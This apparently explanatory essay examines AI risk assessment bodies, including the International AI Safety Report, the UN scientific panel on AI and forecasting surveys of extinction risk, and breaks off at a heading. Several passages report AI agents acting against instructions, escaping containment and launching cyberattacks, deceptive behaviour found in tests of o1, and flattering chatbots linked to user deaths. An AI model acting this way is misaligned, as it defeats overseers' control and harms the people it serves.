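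Dobbe argues that AI researchers confuse safety with the reliability of a model. A model can do what its designers expect and still cause harm if a hospital or a court uses it badly. In his view, designers can build safety only into the whole system. He also objects to calling harms "unintended" when people could have foreseen the malfunction that caused them, because the word makes a decision look like an accident.

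Dobbe's strongest claim is that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Software is easy to extend, so designers keep adding functions until nobody can anticipate everything it will do, a problem system-safety engineers call the curse of flexibility. General-purpose AI is an extreme case. Engineers normally identify hazards by asking what a machine is for and where people will use it, but these systems have no fixed purpose or setting. He therefore doubts that adding safeguards after training will be enough.

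The 2026 edition addresses part of this criticism by discussing where people deploy systems, the commercial pressure to cut corners and ways to help society recover when safeguards fail. It also lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers, so Bengio's team evidently sought out a critic. But much of its chapter on managing risk still deals with testing, training and monitoring models. The writers also could not easily adopt Dobbe's conclusion, because saying that nobody can make general-purpose AI safe would come close to telling governments to restrict it.

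The related complaint that the report has too little social science applies more to the writing team than to the project as a whole. The senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the political scientist Helen Margetts. But they comment on a draft written by others, after the main questions and most of the evidence are already in place.

### How much to trust the companies' evidence

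For the interim report, Bengio excluded input from the private sector "to avoid conflicts of interest", though the panel still included Kitano of Sony, whom Japan had nominated. Bengio then invited evidence from companies for the next edition, on the grounds that they had driven recent advances and did much of the research on risk. Fourteen companies reviewed that 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, reviewed the following edition.

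Like the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report still depends on companies' research. The 2026 report relied on AI companies' security analyses for evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Its estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT came from OpenAI. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure, because OpenAI holds the conversations.

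The writers mark references from AI companies with an asterisk, and in 2025 they warned that economic incentives "may bias the evidence that private companies collect about their own systems". They called evidence from independent evaluators especially valuable. But independence is a matter of degree. One of the 2025 edition's main findings about deceptive behaviour came from tests that OpenAI had commissioned Apollo Research to run on OpenAI's own o1 model.

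The likely direction of the bias also matters. A company has an obvious reason to say its product is safe, but admitting that it cannot rule out its model helping novices to make biological weapons, as several companies did in 2025, could invite regulation. Sceptics reply that such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is. The admissions are still better evidence than reassurances would be, particularly as the companies then added safeguards, which cost money and can annoy customers.

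### Does the report understate the danger?

Bengio's own public statements are some of the best support for the complaint that the report is too mild. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), used much blunter language than the report does in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026. He said that AI agents from leading companies had acted in "unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions", escaping containment and launching cyberattacks on their own. He added that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks yet offered "no convincing technical solutions".

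Seven months earlier, the report he chaired had described technical safeguards as "improving" but with "significant limitations". He was responsible for both statements, so a difference in panel membership cannot explain the contrast. The report had to be neutral on policy and represent people who thought loss of control implausible, while the speech was an appeal for action. But most of the incidents he described in the speech became public only after the report came out, and they gave him new grounds for alarm.

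The incidents do not show that the report was wrong about the systems it assessed. By its definition, loss of control requires that people cannot regain control, or can do so only at extreme cost, and the companies were able to stop their agents. But the incidents make one of the report's caveats look less reassuring. In February the writers could say that the relevant behaviour had appeared in rudimentary forms in the laboratory, but by September agents had broken into real systems belonging to other organisations.

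## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel's 40 members review published research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They present their findings to governments each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, five researchers in Sweden argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence from governments or companies.

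### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023, proposed the panel. Governments then had to decide who would choose its members. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a May 2025 draft under which a 20-member appointment committee would have chosen them, with governments nominating half the committee and Guterres appointing the other half. In the final version, resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General recommends all 40 panel members and the General Assembly appoints them.

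The UN General Assembly asked for an open call with published criteria. Guterres was to seek expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographic and gender balance, and to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. No more than two members may share a nationality, and UN employees cannot serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel has no quota for any discipline and no limit on the total number of company employees. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* warned that the cap of two per nationality or affiliation could exclude world-class talent.

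More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 seats in five weeks, according to the UN's *FAQ*, or about 65 applicants per seat. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The FAQ lists the selection criteria but doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed them. The panel has 19 women and 21 men.

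The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states cast no vote. The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and told the organisation to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to a UN meeting summary (UN, 2026). AP (2026) reported that the United States also would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it objected to "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

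The panel has no power to regulate and its reports may not prescribe policy, so the objection about regulation is weak. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because outsiders can read the selection criteria but cannot see why one qualified applicant got a seat and another did not.

Ukraine objected to only one candidate, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. Its representative saw a potential conflict of interest in Neznamov's role at a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding support from the other 39. The United Kingdom voted for the list but urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

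### Who the members are

The count below relies on the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*.

| Main discipline | Members | Of whom developers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 31 | At least 8 |
| Physics | 2 | 1 |
| Economics | 1 | 1 |
| Law | 1 | 1 |
| Coastal science | 1 | 0 |
| Journalism | 1 | 0 |
| Media and communications | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine | 1 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | At least 11 |

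A few placements are debatable. Martha Palmer works in both computer science and linguistics, and Leslie Teo is an economist who now runs AI products.

Six of the developers work for companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing) and Neznamov (Sberbank). Some are senior, including Barral, whose title CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* gave as senior director for research and engineering. Tuka Alhanai, Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski hold research posts but helped found AI firms. Bengio counts as a developer because of LawZero, and Teo because AI Singapore, a national programme, builds a language model for Southeast Asia. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

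Developers therefore hold just over a quarter of the seats, so they hardly dominate the panel. Computer scientists hold more than three-quarters, a larger share than on the first AI100 panel. The resolution called for an interdisciplinary perspective, but the panel has 31 computer scientists, one economist and one philosopher.

The panel is far more international than AAAI's or AI100's. Its members have 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. But the rule is based on nationality, and some members work outside their home countries. At least seven work in the United States, including a Senegalese and a Latvian at Princeton, an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a member from Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. Of the eight members from African countries, at least four have their main posts in Europe or North America. They may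 know conditions at home very well, and one of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. Still, counting members by employer would show much closer ties to rich universities than the list of nationalities suggests.

### Writing a report in four months

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The co-chairs explained their procedure to the General Assembly on 19 June. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of that session.

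The panel chose seven themes and set up a working group for each. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and all members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, the panel added an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. The editorial group met weekly and made urgent decisions about the text. Relying on volunteers probably gave more influence to members who had spare time or whose employers were willing to give them time. The panel has not listed who wrote each section or who sat in the editorial group.

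Three people from the United Nations University also helped with drafting and editing, and answered to the panel on content. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN system, including UNESCO and the human rights office.

### What the panel reported

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described very fast progress. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. The length of software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel expected that if this continued, agents would soon be able to complete tasks that take people days or weeks.

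The panel was hopeful about AI built for particular purposes, provided that local services could use it. In India, AI had helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved sight because a care network could treat them. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised maths practice scores by 48%, but students who used it did worse than others once they had to work without it. A tutoring version that gave guided hints raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the later harm.

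Many of the harms the report describes are already happening. The panel cited an estimate that images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been turned into sexualised deepfakes. It linked chatbots that flatter and agree with their users to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It warned that the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also said that scientists could not guarantee that agents would obey instructions, and that cases of disobedience were accumulating.

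The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. It also counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that few came with any measure of whether they worked.

The report leaves out military AI because the General Assembly limited the panel to civilian uses. As with the first AI100 report, the members had no say in that omission.

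### Independence from governments

Tucker and colleagues, the critics who responded a week later, work at Umeå University. Their article discloses that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel. She therefore had some stake in the panel's success and knew what its designers had intended.

The critics first discussed the role of governments. States created the panel and appointed its members, and its report had to be ready for a diplomatic meeting on 6 and 7 July. The critics said it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's text, as they do at the IPCC, or whether the panel set its own agenda.

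The UN had answered the first question in its FAQ, stating that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The panel also wrote that it had full discretion over the content. The critics overlooked this published rule, though the rule does not prove that people followed it.

Doubts about whether the panel sets its own agenda are harder to dismiss. Bengio said the panel had chosen its own seven themes, but the panel also wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", which sounds more like a technical agency than an independent scientific body. The General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether to continue the panel's terms of reference, so members who want the panel to survive have a reason not to offend too many governments. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the panel's secretariat, has its own policy aims and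 helped review the applicants. Tucker and colleagues want a firm separation between that office and the scientific work.

### Interests and donors

Every candidate had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The General Assembly did not require anyone to publish them. Before the report came out, the EU (2026) asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest, pointing out that many members had ties to large technology firms, AI laboratories or state research bodies.

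Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could attend its meetings or see its documents, and that members raised concerns with one another about undue influence. These measures make it harder for a company to interfere from outside, but do much less to address the influence of a company employee on the panel, which was what the EU had asked about.

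Tucker and colleagues compare the panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them and can act on what it finds. The UN panel's published rules provide for neither a public database nor a review committee. Tucker and colleagues recommend both, along with rules on when a member must step aside.

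The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It did not publish the amounts, the conditions, or how much of the help was in kind. The critics stressed that this was not evidence of capture, but they found it awkward that a body worried about concentrated power depended on three rich countries and a technology fortune. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money. Bengio used the June session to ask governments for more funding for in-person meetings. A panel that has to keep asking for money is in a weaker position than one with a fixed budget, which is a good argument for the critics' proposal that donors pay into a common pool.

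### What happened to the disagreements

The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel instead presented a smooth consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". The panel actually wrote that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", which means only that nobody had to accept the whole report. The critics' version would mean that all 40 members rejected something in it.

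Bengio had said in June that each member could read the whole text at the end of the writing period and either sign off or object, and that the report would record any objection. Nobody objected, and no member could have vetoed the majority's view. This answers part of the criticism, although the panel left the procedure out of the report, where readers would look for it.

But he also said that seeking consensus sometimes meant writing about what "a sufficient majority" agreed on. A view that too few members shared could therefore be left out without anyone dissenting, much as the critics suspected. Ressa made a similar admission when she told governments that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center". She concluded that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That doesn't follow, because if the text is near the middle of the members' views, some of them presumably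 found it too alarming.

The critics' charge fits some subjects better than others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported wide disagreement about the economy. It cited a study that found relative employment falling by about 15% among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that showed almost no effect. Its forecasts ranged from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output grows tenfold while wages collapse. But it gave no range of opinion on loss of control, where experts disagree at least as much. Even the brief summaries in Bengio's other report mention that some experts find the danger implausible. The UN panel also did not use calibrated language, so "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in two.

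### Whose evidence the panel used

Tucker and colleagues are largely right that the panel warned about companies testing their own systems and then relied on companies' evidence, but that evidence varies in quality. One example they give, the estimate of how fast the length of tasks agents can complete is growing, comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR needs developers' cooperation to test some models early, so "developer-adjacent" is a fair description, but it does not sell the systems it measures.

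The panel's discussion of hacking draws on Anthropic's account of its Mythos model, which found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. A claim like that is easy to check because the software's maintainers can see whether the flaw exists. The panel also cited Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and does not build Mythos. Mozilla had been fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month, and fixed 423 in April 2026 after it began using advanced models.

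Other claims are much harder to check. The panel wrote that AI developers were reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code. Its only source was a blog post by Google's chief executive, so the panel was applying one company's figure about itself to developers in general.

A passage on healthcare raises a more direct question about membership. The panel reported that an AI assistant in "a national digital health application" had reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". It named neither the product nor the country, but its reference leads to a magazine article about an assistant from the health business of Sberbank, where Neznamov is a managing director. That assistant runs on GigaChat, Sberbank's own model. The panel also listed AI Journey, a conference which Sberbank organises, among the places where developers and governments already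 talk.

None of this shows that Neznamov supplied either passage, and any member could have found the article. But recusal rules are meant to cover cases like an accuracy figure for a product of a member's employer, and only readers who followed the footnote would notice the connection.

Companies hold most of the data on their own systems, so the panel could not have avoided their evidence altogether. It could have marked where it relied on that evidence, as the International AI Safety Report does with asterisks, but it lists publications by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without marking them.

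### Whether prominent members set the priorities

The critics objected partly because they thought the everyday harms of existing systems got much less space than frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some prominent members study. They did not doubt those members' integrity.

The imbalance is smaller than they suggest when measured by the space given to each subject. Of the eight main findings, two are mostly about advanced systems evading tests or human control. The others cover subjects such as concentrated ownership, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights. The emphasis is clearer in the executive summary, and especially in the publicity. At the launch, the UN (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science could not guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". His co-chair Ressa, a journalist, made a more alarming statement, calling the risks "to societies, to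 security, and to our species" too high.

The match with members' research extends well beyond catastrophic risk. The finding that AI neglects most of the world's languages relies on a paper co-written by one member, Anna Korhonen. The pages on children cite Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online, and the explanation of why chatbots state falsehoods so fluently comes from an article by Bernhard Schölkopf and a co-author. The warning that AI is eroding a "shared reality" is close to what Ressa has argued for years. Members seem to have written about what they knew, as one would expect when they choose their own working groups. This led them to cover the subjects that the critics found overdone, but also several that the critics wanted more of.

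Dignum had a view on the question before the panel existed. The 2019 article *No red lines* reported that she had threatened to leave the European Commission's expert group if its guidelines kept their passage on long-term concerns. Critics have research agendas too, though that does not make the criticism wrong.

The critics' last objection was that the panel had portrayed existing rules as unfit for frontier models, and so risked pushing governments towards hasty use of discretionary power. Their example was a US export-control order of June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The order came before the report, so the report cannot have prompted it. The panel also wrote that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question was how to apply them. But elsewhere it called current instruments fragmented and insufficient, so a minister could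 cite the report in support of either view.

### One scientist, two reports

Bengio has less power on the UN panel than over the International AI Safety Report, where he appoints the writers and decides the final wording. Guterres proposed the UN panel's members, and they elected Bengio, who shares the chair with someone from a different profession and part of the world. The panel's report also doesn't mention the approach to safe AI that LawZero is developing.

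The two reports nevertheless have much in common. The UN panel cited the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times and listed it twice in the references, under separate numbers. It drew on that report for the claim that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill and for the "evidence dilemma" about when governments should act. The panel included the dilemma in its executive summary, and the UN presented it as the central challenge in its launch statement.

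Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian member of the UN panel, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, have also served on Bengio's advisory panel for the Safety Report. Mark Coeckelbergh, the UN panel's philosopher, sat on the European Commission's expert group with Dignum.

Some overlap is useful. The UN panel had four months to write its report, and Bengio had already led three large reviews of much the same research. A shared chair can also prevent duplication. The UN panel covered many of the broader effects that the 2026 Safety Report had left to it and others, including effects on education, farming and languages.

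The drawback is that the two reports cannot confirm each other as two separate groups could. A government official who finds the evidence dilemma in both may take it for the agreed view of two groups, one of more than a hundred experts and one of 40, when the second group took it from the first. The same caution applies to loss of control, because Bengio has strong public views on it and a role in both reports. Agreement between the UN panel and a group with different leaders, such as AI100's third panel, is better evidence that experts share a concern.

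## Forecasting panels that report each group of experts separately

All 40 members of the UN panel accepted one text, so readers cannot tell whether its computer scientists worry more about AI than its economist or its philosopher does. Forecasting studies can allow such comparisons because their organisers ask every participant the same questions, record the answers as numbers and publish the results for each group.

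### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about elections, prices and other events a year or two away. They are usually not specialists in the subjects they forecast.

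The institute wrote to universities, companies and organisations that work on extinction risks, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Analysts then chose the applicants with the most expertise, judging by their publications and work history. The final group had 32 specialists in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological risks and nine in climate, plus 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity.

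The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, specialists with specialists and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two kinds of participant argued with each other.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and reasoning, and members revised their numbers a last time.

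The institute set money aside to reward accurate forecasts on questions that would be answered within a few years. A bonus that couldn't be paid until 2100 would be little incentive, so for the distant questions participants also predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would say, and earned more for getting close. This method is called reciprocal scoring. Ezra Karger, who led the research, explained the reasoning in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people rewarded for matching superforecasters did about as well on short-term questions as people rewarded for being right, and both groups did better than people with no reward. However, the tournament's headline figures are participants' own beliefs, which reciprocal scoring did not directly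 reward.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| AI causes | By | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

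AI specialists thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. They thought extinction by 2030 was 200 times as likely, though both groups gave it a tiny probability.

Answers varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Most of the 29 AI specialists who answered the question about extinction by 2100 gave figures between one in a thousand and near certainty. The 15 generalists' answers were closer together but still differed by a factor of ten or more.

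Specialists in other risks also tended to worry more about their own subject than superforecasters did. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, and superforecasters put it at 0.07%. But specialists were not more pessimistic about every risk. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record offers some guide, at about 0.004%.

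The two groups also agreed more about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities, and AI specialists expected one in 2046 and superforecasters in 2060. AI specialists expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. If real assessment panels behaved like this, replacing AI researchers with good general forecasters would change a report's chapter on capabilities much less than its chapters on the economy and catastrophe.

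### Four months of argument

AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% at the start to 3% at the end, while superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the specialists' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start.

Even this modest movement may not be due to persuasion. Karger pointed out that news about AI safety during those months could have reassured the specialists. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also noted that 51% of specialists had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the later figures may partly reflect who stayed.

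*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. This is easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that they would not be embarrassed by the outcome for decades, than if they weighed the evidence impartially. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

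The format may also have been at fault. Participants argued in online comment threads, and one recalled teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Karger remembered a specialist basing a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replying that this was just one philosopher's opinion. An AI100 panel might do better because its members spend a year on a shared text and often know one another.

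In April and May 2023, the institute ran a follow-up that gave participants a better chance to persuade each other. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, study each other's arguments for eight weeks. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger thought the groups largely understood each other by the end, but their estimates barely converged. The organisers also looked for questions about events before 2030 that would settle the argument, but the best one they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

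Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100 at about 90%. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included some short of extinction. The groups disagreed mostly about when the danger would come. A long-range assessment that looks only 15 years ahead, as AI100's first report did, could make these sceptics seem much less concerned than they are.

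### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Measure | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
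| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters underestimated AI by more than the specialists did, though the specialists were also badly surprised. This supports the view that people close to a fast-moving technology see some things earlier.

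On climate technology, by contrast, superforecasters were more accurate than specialists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, specialists by more. On these questions, specialists expected faster technical change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

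Members of both groups typically failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the existing trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of AI researchers, had cited a similar result from politics, where experts predicted worse than crude extrapolation, and expressed the hope that combining many forecasts would help. In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not clearly beat the trend.

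The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these near-term questions and how much danger they saw by 2100, so that accuracy does not show whose forecasts of extinction to believe. People who were good at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk, and superforecasters predicted those answers better than specialists did. But Hadshar explains that the superforecasters' whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another.

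### Who agrees to take part

Karger called the specialists "a convenience sample", meaning the people who applied and were willing to spend months on the project. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. About 44% of the specialists had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work related to existential risk. The group therefore probably contained more people worried about AI than a random sample of AI researchers would.

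Other selection effects worked in the opposite direction. Karger suggested that some of the most alarmed specialists were too busy trying to reduce the risks to enter a tournament about them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, which would have left the remaining superforecasters more worried than usual.

Surveys of ordinary AI researchers offer a rough check on the tournament's 3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading outlets for AI research. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The survey covered broader outcomes than the tournament and also had selection problems, but its results give no sign that 3% was unusually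 high for the field.

Selection can also happen before a panel invites anyone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with basic AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. Either way, a panel that recruits people who have studied the risk will usually recruit people who take it seriously.

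How organisers ask for a number can matter more than whom they ask. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When it showed the same people the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again, their median fell to one in 30 million. Many may have meant only that the risk was very low, since some people in a later test picked the lowest number on offer. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the specialists, so it is unclear how much their estimate of 3% would change.

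### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute began a three-year panel that comes much closer to testing whether discipline matters. Every month it surveys computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and the public. It began with 68 economists, most of them professors, 119 people who work on AI policy at organisations such as RAND, Brookings, AI Now and the Centre for the Governance of AI, 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public. The policy group is defined by job, so some of its members may well have trained in economics or computer science.

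*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first full report, found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters mostly agreed with these experts, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress, as they had in the tournament. The experts also expected much faster progress than the public did.

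This is the best evidence so far against the idea that adding economists to a panel of computer scientists will make its forecasts more cautious. But economists who agree to answer questions about AI every month for three years have probably thought about it more than most economists. Everyone on the panel also answers the same questions, whereas members of a panel such as AI100's second one can influence which harms get a chapter. A member's discipline could strongly affect that choice even if it hardly affects their forecasts.

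The larger disagreements were among individuals. One early question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. People who thought it likely often cited the head of DeepMind, who had said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. People who thought it unlikely tended to ignore or dismiss companies' statements. One of them cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

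Forecasts can also be less clear than they look. The institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of events. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute first reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate and that 23% of colleagues would exaggerate it would have given the same answer as one who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. A reader noticed the error, and the institute revised its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*. A consensus report rarely gives readers enough detail to catch a mistake like this.

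The panel can also divide a vague fear into answerable questions. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's fourth round of questions, which asked about AI speeding up AI research, the step that an intelligence explosion would require.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round of its panel, by which time the institute could repeat a question from the summer of 2025. Keeping the same panel members lets researchers see whether those people have changed their minds, while AI100 has to compare one group of authors with another.

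### Earlier surveys and what changed the answers

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported each group's answers separately in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence gave an average 24% chance that the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad for humanity, on the scale of an existential catastrophe. The average was 18% among attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and 6% among members of a Greek AI society.

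The overall average was 18%, largely because 72 of the 170 respondents came from the general intelligence conference. Weighting the four groups equally would have produced 14%. Twenty-nine of the 100 most-cited researchers responded, although Müller and Bostrom had told them that the results would reflect the field's real views only if nearly everyone answered.

In 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, surveyed authors at the main machine learning conferences. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. This regional gap among machine learning researchers was larger than the gap the institute later found between disciplines. AAAI's two panels had no members employed in China, an imbalance that would not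 show up in a count of computer scientists.

Changes in wording produced differences just as large. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Researchers also gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster, but the median was 10% when the question specified that the disaster would result from people's inability to control AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered each version, and presumably the mention of losing control made the danger easier to picture.

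Events between surveys may also have changed the forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, including some who had answered in 2016, whose expectations about human-level AI had hardly changed. From the 2022 AI Impacts survey to the 2023 one, however, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, but AI Impacts also recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two.

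### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

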